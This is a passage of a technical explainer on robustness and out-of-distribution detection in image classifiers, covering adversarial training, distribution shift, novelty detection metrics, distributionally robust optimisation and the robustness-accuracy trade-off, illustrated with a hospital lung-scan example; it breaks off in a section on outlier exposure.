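# Balancing robustness with generalisation to unknown observations in machine learning systems

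## Basic ideas of robust training, novelty detection and updating

A machine learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its builders fit its internal numbers, called parameters, to labelled examples and usually test it on further examples from the same source. In use, it also receives inputs that differ from those examples. Someone may have altered an input to cause an error, new equipment may have changed what inputs look like, or an input may belong to a category missing from the training data. Robustness is the ability to keep classifying correctly when inputs change, especially when an attacker chooses the change. Generalisation to unknown observations is the ability to classify unfamiliar inputs that fit the known categories, recognise those that do not, and eventually learn from them. Improving one of these abilities often weakens another.

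Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to classify lung scans as healthy, benign nodule or cancer. The network receives three difficult scans. In the first, someone has changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. The second comes from a scanner the hospital bought last week. The third shows a lung infection that is not in the training data.

Medical imaging models may encounter manipulated images, unfamiliar scanners and new diseases. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, point out that automated approval of insurance claims would give people an incentive to submit fraudulent images, and that a drug company might be tempted to alter follow-up scans to make its drug look effective. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (2026) lists scanner type and acquisition settings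 among the differences that can lower a model's accuracy when it moves from a large cancer centre to a community hospital. New diseases also emerge, as COVID-19 did.

The network assigns one of its three labels to every input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the more familiar example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which cannot label a fish correctly if its training included no fish. The network's confidence is also an unreliable warning. Its last step usually turns scores into probabilities that add up to 100% over the known classes, so for the infected lung, the full 100% is divided among three wrong labels, and one may receive nearly all of it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution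 as the training data.

### Average risk, worst-case risk and adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average risk:

E[loss(f(x), y)]

Here x is a scan, y is its correct label and f(x) is the network's output. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and E is the average over scans from the usual source. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average risk equals the error rate. One minus the error rate is the clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated test scans that the network classifies correctly.

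For an attacker the average is beside the point. To measure security, the builder first writes down a threat model, the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. With images the usual choice is a limit, written ε, on how far any pixel value may move. The worst-case risk is then:

E[max over allowed changes d of loss(f(x + d), y)]

The maximum is taken inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different change for every scan. With the same 0-or-1 loss, robust accuracy is 1 minus the worst-case risk. It is the share of test scans that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the limit.

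Worst-case risk can be much higher than average risk. *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to tell malignant from benign nodules in lung CT scans. It classified 75.40% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 26.92% after an attack changed pixel values by at most 0.002. The average risk was therefore about 0.25 and the worst-case risk at least 0.73. The true worst-case risk may be higher because an attack is a search and can miss the most damaging change. Robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

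Adversarial training lowers the worst-case risk directly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attack, the program starts from a random point within the allowed distance of a training scan. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit, and repeats. In the outer problem, the correction, the program keeps the scan's true label and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered scan. The search then starts again on the corrected network, because the worst change may have changed.

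The inner search is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had similar heights, which suggests that one run usually finds a change about as bad as any that this type of search can find, although a rare, much higher peak remains possible. On the lung scans, adversarial training raised accuracy under the 0.002 attack from 26.92% to 67.72%, still below the ordinary network's 75.40% on untouched images. Adversarial training also often lowers accuracy on untouched images, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026).

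### Two kinds of shift

The scan from the new scanner is a case of covariate shift, in which inputs look different but the correct label for any given input stays the same. A good classifier should still find a tumour whichever machine produced the scan. The infected lung is a case of new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift, in which inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. Improving the classifier's accuracy on its three classes cannot help here, because none of them is the correct label.

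*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also classifies manipulated images as covariate shift. This fits the definition, because tampering changes the pixels but not the patient's diagnosis. In practice, the changes a new scanner makes to images don't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker looks for the change that harms its performance most. An input that differs from the training data through either kind of shift is called novel or, more often in the literature, out-of-distribution (OOD).

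Hospitals can miss new-class shift if they watch only their usual measures. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. Their classifier was designed to detect 14 kinds of abnormality, and its overall performance on these hardly changed during the first wave. A statistical test that compared batches of new images and classifier outputs with earlier ones did detect the shift, after a delay. Kore and colleagues also warn that a classifier that can only label images as normal or abnormal may label a novel disease as normal.

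### Detecting novel inputs and abstaining

A novelty detector scores one input at a time, giving higher scores to more unusual inputs, and treats an input as novel if its score exceeds a threshold. A very simple score is 100% minus the classifier's highest class probability. Other scores measure how far a scan's features, the internal numbers the network computes before outputting a label, are from those of the training scans.

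When the score passes the threshold, the system can abstain, which means declining to classify the scan and passing it to a radiologist or another fallback. Whether it should abstain on scans from the new scanner is a policy choice. Yang and colleagues note that most image classifiers ought to cope with covariate shift, but that a medical classifier may deliberately reject anything that departs from its training data. An unusual input need not lead to a wrong answer, so rejecting every unusual input can also reject some that the system would have classified correctly. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed that a monitor can flag harmless changes, using two public chest X-ray classifiers and monitors that compared batches of 200 images. When the networks' features were shifted in directions that left every output unchanged, a monitor of those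 features raised an alarm all six times.

Two figures describe how well a detector separates novel from familiar inputs. AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. Suppose three ordinary scans score 1, 2 and 4, and two scans of the infection score 3 and 5. Of the six possible pairs, the infected scan has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. (Medical papers also use AUROC to grade the diagnosis itself, with diseased and healthy patients in place of novel and familiar inputs.)

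AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Suppose the hospital tests its detector on 1,000 ordinary scans and 100 scans of the infection. It sets the threshold so that 950 ordinary scans pass and the other 50 go to a radiologist unnecessarily. If 30 of the infected scans also pass, FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

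Papers calculate this measure in two ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition just given. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reverse it, setting the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and then reporting the share of familiar inputs that set off a false alarm. Under this reversed definition, the hospital's detector could catch 95 of the 100 infected scans and wrongly flag 400 of the 1,000 ordinary ones, giving a result of 40% instead of 30%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces both conventions through papers that cite one another and switch between them without explanation. Results under the reversed definition are better described as false alarms at 95% detection, to distinguish them from FPR95.

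### Learning a new class and forgetting old ones

Once radiologists have labelled enough of the rejected scans, the hospital can train its network to recognise a fourth class. The cleanest way is to retrain it from scratch on all the scans, but the old ones may no longer be available, or there may be too many to process at each update. Class-incremental learning instead adds new classes to one classifier in stages, without full access to the earlier training data.

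Training a model on something new can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier accuracy or robustness. The network uses the same parameters to recognise cancer and the infection, so a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Continual Novelty Detection*, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) measured the loss of accuracy in a network that learned 200 classes of small photographs in ten stages of 20. When they kept 25 old images per class and mixed them into later training, average accuracy at the end was 26.20% and average forgetting was 24.72 percentage points. With 50 images per class, accuracy rose to 32.09% and forgetting fell to 14.2 points.

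### Why the three abilities interfere

Robust training flattens the model's response to changes in its input. Han and colleagues explain this by approximating the loss for a small change d:

loss(x + d) ≈ loss(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The vector g holds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and the matrix H describes how those slopes change. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the slope term can add at most ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. For an imaginary scan of 512 × 512 pixels (262,144 in total) with a slope of 0.01 at every pixel, a limit of 0.002 allows these tiny changes to add about 5.2 to the loss. In the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, a loss of 5.2 corresponds to a probability of about half a percent for the correct label. Adversarial training reduces the slopes and the curvature, but Han and colleagues argue that it can also smooth away useful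 detail. They found that accuracy fell less when they had far more training images.

A novelty detector that relies on a network's features cannot tell an infected lung from a healthy one if the network gives both the same features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse and notes that smoothness does not prevent it, since a constant function is perfectly smooth. Ordinary training can also encourage collapse, because a network may ignore any measurement that does not help it distinguish the known classes. Its features may then stay the same even if that measurement takes a value a thousand times its usual size, which in medical data would probably be worth noticing. But forcing the network to track every measurement can make classification harder, because some measurements are irrelevant.

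Smoothness and sensitivity can coexist in principle. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a pair of bounds for any two inputs:

K_L × (distance between inputs) ≤ (distance between features) ≤ K_U × (distance between inputs)

The upper bound stops a small change in the input from having a large effect on the features, and the lower bound stops different inputs from producing the same features. For the hospital, tampering of 0.002 per pixel would barely change the features, while an infection would change them a lot.

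The weak point of robust training is its reliance on pixel distance, which is a crude guide to what an image means. A change that is small in pixels may be the one that matters to the patient. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Within that limit, they turned digits into other digits by hand, as human viewers confirmed, and the network's answers matched the viewers' in only 12% of cases. The network kept its original answer, as guaranteed, on images where the answer should have changed. Handwritten digits are an easy case and the limit was unusually generous, so the figure does not carry over to lung scans,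 but the mechanism applies wherever the threat model includes changes that alter the true label.

Updating disturbs both robustness and novelty detection because it changes the parameters they depend on. Unless the update includes adversarial training, nothing in it keeps the slopes small. A detector may also rely on outdated records, such as the average features of each class, computed before the update changed those features. Aljundi and colleagues found that detection became worse over successive stages, even for images that the network still classified correctly. Images that the network had forgotten were also hard to tell from images of classes it had never learned. In the test with 25 stored images per class, the simple probability score had an error of 46.5% on this task, where guessing gives 50%. A hospital system with this problem could send familiar diseases to radiologists as if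 they were new.

These dependencies suggest an order of work for the builder:

1. Write down the threat model, choose the worst cases and train the classifier against them. This comes first because the detector will use the features that this training produces.
2. Decide which unfamiliar inputs the classifier should still label and which it should reject.
3. Build the novelty detector on the trained network, and test it against people who try to manipulate its score as well as against honest novelty.
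4. Set the threshold for abstaining according to how many scans the radiologists can take and how many errors the hospital will tolerate among the rest. For some abstaining classifiers there are formal limits on those errors.
5. Label the rejected scans and use them to add classes, and train against new kinds of attack as they come to light.
6. Before releasing each update, check the new data for tampering, refit the detector and its threshold, and measure clean accuracy, robust accuracy and detection again on old and new classes alike.

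## Choosing which worst cases to train against, and what it costs

Robust training starts with a decision about which worst cases matter. That decision determines what the classifier can withstand and much of what it loses on ordinary inputs. The usual options all fit one formula, in which the builder looks for the classifier f that minimises:

max over P in S of E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

P is a distribution, which describes which inputs and labels occur and how often. S is the set of distributions the builder wants to prepare for, and E_P is the average under P. If S contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to the average risk. Adding distributions to S can raise the maximum but never lower it, and it leaves the classifier with fewer patterns it can safely rely on.

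### Three ways to define the worst case

The threat model for the lung scans is one way to define S, since changing the pixels of many scans by up to ε slightly changes the training distribution. This definition suits tampering better than it suits a new scanner, which changes all its images in similar ways and may change them by more than ε.

If the builder knows which kinds of case are at risk, S can be a list of groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the model to lower the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 900 scans from an old scanner and on 60% of 100 scans from a new one. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but Group DRO would concentrate on the scans from the new scanner.

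*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) shows that group DRO alone fails with large neural networks. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, so its training loss is close to zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. The errors appear only on new examples. Sagawa and Hashimoto therefore limited how closely the network fit the training data, by stopping training early or strengthening a penalty on large parameters. Group DRO then raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

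A builder who has no list of groups can let S contain every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. This is the general form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). One version changes the weight of each training case, up to a cap. If the cap is ten times the original weight, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the tenth of cases with the highest loss, so training minimises the average loss in that tenth, which is a measure of tail risk.

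Take two models. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.9 on the other 10%. Model B has a loss of 0.3 on 90% and 0.5 on 10%. Their worst-case averages depend on the cap:

| Most that any case may count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 (worst tenth) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Model A is better when the cap is below about 3.3, and model B is better above that. We can't determine the right cap from the training data, because it depends on how different next year's patients might be.

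### Sets that are too large or miss the real change

A high cap magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. Suppose a classifier always picks the correct one of two labels, with the same confidence each time, but 2% of the training labels are wrong. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over all cases is lowest when that confidence is 98%. The mislabelled cases have the highest losses, so they all fall in the worst tenth and make up a fifth of it, and the average loss in that tenth is lowest at a confidence of 80%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled cases make up half of the worst tenth, and the best confidence for every scan falls to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

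Setting the limit on pixel changes too high does similar damage. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on untouched inputs. But an attacker who can move the number by ε can always reach a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more robust. If the attacker could move the number by only a tenth of ε, only inputs within that distance of a stripe's edge would be vulnerable, and the classifier that follows the stripes would keep about 80% robust accuracy.

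Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, note that guarding against every nearby distribution can make predictions too conservative, which led to alternatives such as Group DRO. They study a different problem, in which the set of distributions to guard against can be only partly determined from the training data.

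The model predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. The training data come from several environments, such as different laboratories, whose measurements are shifted relative to one another. Hidden factors may influence both the measurements and the number to be predicted, so a weight that works well in one environment can give poor predictions in another. The builder can work out the true weight in any direction in which the training data include a shift, but in other directions many weights fit the data equally well.

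For a single unseen direction, the worst-case squared error is:

s × (C + |w|)² + error from familiar shifts + ordinary error

Here s is the strength of the unseen shift, w is the weight the model uses in that direction, and C is the largest true weight that the data allow. C and |w| are added because the true weight might have the opposite sign to w. Suppose C is 1. The unseen shift then adds 2.25s to the worst-case error of a model with a weight of 0.5, but only s if the weight is zero. If the weight of 0.5 lowers the ordinary error by 0.5, it reduces the total error only when s is below 0.4. For strong unseen shifts, the best model gives these directions no weight. Kostin and colleagues call this abstaining, although the model still makes a prediction from its other inputs. Even this model's error grows in proportion to s, whereas the best achievable error levels off as familiar shifts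 become stronger.

One test of the idea was to predict the activity of 28 genes in single cells, each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off as in training, two existing robust methods did best. When some test cells had a different gene switched off, both methods did worse than ordinary least squares, which has no protection against shifts. The predictor built for unseen shifts did better, and its lead grew with the share of unfamiliar cells. The theory covers only linear models, but neural networks have a comparable weakness, since training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another.

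### A problem in which robustness must cost accuracy

Even a sensible threat model may force a classifier to give up some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an invented problem with two labels, +1 and −1. Each case has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p = 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, then η is 0.03 and any one weak feature is almost useless.

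Together, the weak features are excellent. Averaging d independent noise terms divides their standard deviation by √d, so for a case labelled +1:

mean of the average ÷ its standard deviation = η ÷ (1/√d) = η√d = 3

The average has the wrong sign only if the noise lowers it by more than three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker moves every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example, the average goes from three standard deviations above zero to three below, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same attack cannot reverse the strong feature, which would have to move by 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

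No cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. If its clean accuracy is 1 − D, then:

robust accuracy ≤ D × p/(1 − p)

The bound follows from which inputs an attacker can imitate. In clean data, 5% of +1 cases have a strong feature that points to −1 and weak features that point to +1. An attacker can make 95% of −1 cases look just like these. Predicting +1 for such inputs is right for the rare natural cases but wrong for the common attacked ones, while predicting −1 improves robustness but causes errors on clean data. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, which a classifier can reach using only the strong feature.

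The conflict here is a property of the data distribution, so more data would not resolve it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on full training sets but raised it on small training sets of handwritten digits, where the altered images acted as extra examples.

### Do real images force the same conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. They measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets, using the largest difference at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the closest such pair in the training set was 0.212 apart. Attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031, so attacks on two images could produce the same image only if the originals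 were within 0.062 of each other. Photographs of house numbers came closest to that threshold, at 0.094 after they removed three faulty examples.

If classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that resists any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attacker who moves an input by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The classes in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues invented have no such gap, because the random noise has no upper limit and the classes overlap.

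The measurements are not enough to support this argument, because a sample from the invented problem would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair of oppositely labelled cases in a sample of tens of thousands would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack moves each feature by only 0.06. A finite dataset can therefore look well separated even when its underlying distribution forces a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. The perfect classifier also requires knowing every possible member of each class, which no training set provides.

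Their experiments point to a different explanation. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 83.51% of test images. Under a ten-step attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The network was accurate and robust on its training images, but much of this did not carry over to new ones. This gap suggests a shortage of data, although a large network could also produce one by memorising a sample from the invented problem. Adding data is a better test, because more data would not remove a conflict built into the distribution.

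Raghunathan and colleagues take the finite-data view in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). They study robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled examples, which are then added to the original data for robust training. They prove that this removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise. The extra examples seem essential in practice. Yang and colleagues ran a version without them on CIFAR-10 and got clean accuracy of about 84% to 85%, compared with 93.81% for ordinary training.

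Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, consider classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They compare the boundary with the fewest clean errors to the one adversarial training would choose. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the first boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Ignoring the constants, with a limit of ε = 0.01 the boundary could move by up to 0.01 if it is smooth and 0.1 if it has corners.

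This result measures where the boundary lies, but the effect on accuracy also depends on how many cases lie near it. Moving the boundary slightly through a crowded region can cause more errors than moving it far through an empty one. The result is also hard to apply to images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at the usual limit of 0.031 the bound could exceed the range of pixel values. With finite data, the guarantee may need as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, where d is now the number of input dimensions. For ε = 0.1, that is a million examples in two dimensions and 10³⁰ in ten.

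The bound derived above holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers and contrast their own work with earlier results about simple classifiers. The Morris and Tsipras results are compatible because they treat the size of the attack, ε, differently. Tsipras and colleagues set it at twice the mean of the weak features, which is enough to reverse them. Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and show what happens as ε shrinks. The conflict in the invented problem also lessens as the attack gets weaker. If the attacker can move each feature by only a tenth of η, the averaging classifier remains 99.65% accurate.

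The dispute is therefore about whether an attack within the limit can erase the evidence an accurate classifier needs. Yang and colleagues assume it cannot, because the classes are too far apart. Raghunathan and colleagues add that a good classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. For photographs, a shortage of data probably explains much of the lost accuracy, but nobody has shown whether some loss would remain with unlimited data.

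### Setting the balance with TRADES

A builder who faces the trade-off can at least choose how much of each kind of accuracy to keep. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the example with stripes, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The ordinary lung-scan network described earlier had a clean error of 24.60%, and the attack lowered its accuracy by a further 48.48 points.

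Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. For a classifier with several classes, it minimises:

E[loss(f(x), y) + β × max over allowed d of KL(f(x), f(x + d))]

The loss term favours correct answers on untouched inputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the class probabilities differ between the original input and the altered one. This term makes no use of the correct label, so it penalises any change in the output. The weight β sets the balance. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As β grows without limit, the best classifier gives the same output for everything, like the constant classifier in the example with stripes. (The original two-class formula uses a parameter λ that works in the opposite direction, with smaller values giving more weight to robustness.)

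Suppose two networks classify a scan as cancer or healthy, and the scan shows cancer. Network A gives cancer a probability of 90%, which falls to 60% under attack. Network B gives 70%, which falls to 65%. A has a loss of 0.105 and a KL of 0.226, and B has a loss of 0.357 and a KL of 0.006. With β = 1, the totals are 0.33 and 0.36, so A is better. With β = 6, they are 1.46 and 0.39, so B is much better, although it gives the right answer a lower probability on the untouched scan.

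A higher weight doesn't always increase robustness. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lifted robust accuracy from 43.66% to 48.58% and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 84.96% to 84.46%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.83 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. On handwritten digits with a small network, both accuracies were lower at 6 than at 1. It therefore makes sense to try several weights and measure both accuracies at each.

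### The accuracy lost by 186 robust models

Papers on robust training usually report clean and robust accuracy for the new model and leave out what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with a standard group of four attacks. Bunzel compared their clean accuracy with several baselines:

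- the best ordinary model on the same dataset, both overall and up to the year in which the robust model appeared
- the median ordinary model, and the median of the top ten
- an ordinary model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers, or with the closest architecture for which a figure was available

The table gives average gaps in percentage points. "Pixel" limits cap the change at each pixel, measured in steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The "total" limit caps the combined size of all the changes.

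| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, total 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, pixel 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

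The gap to the best ordinary model is what a company gives up if it could otherwise deploy that model. It overstates the effect of robust training, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. The matched comparison, with average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, is closer to that effect. However, Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 models, and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 10 exact matches. Many baseline figures also come from older training methods. For ImageNet, for example, Bunzel used the original published results instead of those from improved training. Some of the matched gaps may therefore be too small.

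The loss depends heavily on the task. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and pixel limit as CIFAR-10, but its matched gap is more than twice as large. With 100 classes, there are more wrong classes an altered image can be mistaken for, and each class has fewer training images.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the pixel limit has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, a step that Amini and colleagues apply after robust training to suppress small variations in the network's features. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, so on 1,000 untouched images it would make 5 errors and the robust model 64. MeanSparse also leads on ImageNet, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024.

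Whether the robust CIFAR-10 model is worth its extra errors depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, as Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network did, and that all errors are equally costly. If q is the share of images that someone has attacked, the two models do equally well when:

(0.995 − 0.936) × (1 − q) = 0.7528 × q

This gives q ≈ 7.3%, or about one image in fourteen. Few systems face attacks that often, so the ordinary model is usually better by this measure. But if an error under attack costs twenty times as much as an ordinary one, as it might with fraudulent insurance claims, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%.

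### Recovering clean accuracy

If a shortage of data causes much of the loss, more data should reduce it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theoretical example in which one labelled case is enough for high ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy needs a number of cases that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Extra photographs help, and so can synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate images resembling their training data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under the pixel limit used additional data. The average clean accuracy of robust models on that test rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those published in 2024. Larger networks and better training contributed too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of data. Synthetic images are also of limited use in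 the hospital, since a generator trained on the three known classes cannot be expected to produce realistic scans of an unknown infection.

Dropout is a remedy that takes less computation. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES with β = 3 on the house-number photographs. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy by 3.74 points and barely changed clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.44 points.

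Training can also use different attack limits for different images. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues, identified the CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could push across the decision boundary with only a tenth of the usual change. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's final robustness but changed its clean accuracy, which was highest at a suitable small limit. Weakening the attack on the other images badly damaged robustness. Full-strength attacks on images near the boundary therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy while adding little robustness. The paper's method uses a weaker, fixed limit for these images and adds a term that keeps the network's outputs consistent between altered versions of the same image. The paper reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 related ones on three datasets of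 small images.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on untouched images and another on attacked images, so that neither has to learn both tasks at once. Each copy has its own settings, and the method keeps a running average of their parameters. After an initial period, it regularly resets both copies to this average so that they don't drift too far apart. The deployed network is this average, so it is no larger than usual, but training has to update two copies. Wang, Mo and colleagues report a better trade-off between the two tasks than earlier methods. A version with three copies also covers two kinds of attack limit.

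If a model already performs well on clean images, making it robust may require changing only a small part of it. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured how strongly adversarial training pushes each parameter of a pretrained image network to change. The top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total. When they set these parameters to zero in a robust network, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 43.60% to 3.70%. Zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the top 5% also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these parameters matter for more than robustness.

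Their method updates only the selected parameters. On CIFAR-10 it beat LoRA, a common method that adapts a large network by training small additions to it, by 3.04 points in clean accuracy and 2.83 points under the 20-step attack. With that network it was also more robust than training all the parameters, although with two others it only came close. It saves memory, but each training step takes as much computation as before. Gains of this size are useful for adapting an existing network but small compared with the gap to the best models. The robust network in these experiments was more than 30 points behind MeanSparse at the same pixel limit.

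A builder can also combine the probabilities from an ordinary classifier and a robust one, for example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. On an untouched scan, the ordinary classifier may give the correct label 99% while the robust one gives it 40% and a wrong label 50%. The combined probability of the correct label is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40, or about 64%, so the system labels the scan correctly despite the robust classifier's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary classifier may give a wrong label 100%, which adds 0.4 to that label's total. The system still chooses the correct label if the robust classifier favours it over the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or 67 percentage points.

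Robust classifiers are often less confident than that. MixedNUTS, a method by Bai and colleagues, therefore adjusts the outputs with a nonlinear formula before combining them, without further training either network. Bunzel reports that it has the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 under the pixel limit, 4.27 points, which puts its clean accuracy at about 95.2%. This is higher than MeanSparse's 93.6%, but MixedNUTS has lower robust accuracy and has to run two networks for every image.

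## Deciding which unfamiliar inputs to classify and which to reject

Robust training prepares a classifier for changes that its builder can describe in advance. The builder must also decide what the system should do with other unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that generalises well labels a car photographed in fog as a car, but a detector tuned to flag any difference from the training photographs rejects it.

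### How training for detection can harm generalisation

Many detectors treat low confidence as a sign of novelty. Outlier exposure strengthens that sign by training the classifier on outliers, which are images of things outside the known classes, alongside the usual labelled examples. It minimises:

E_known[loss(f(x), y)] + α × E_outliers[loss(f(x), uniform)]

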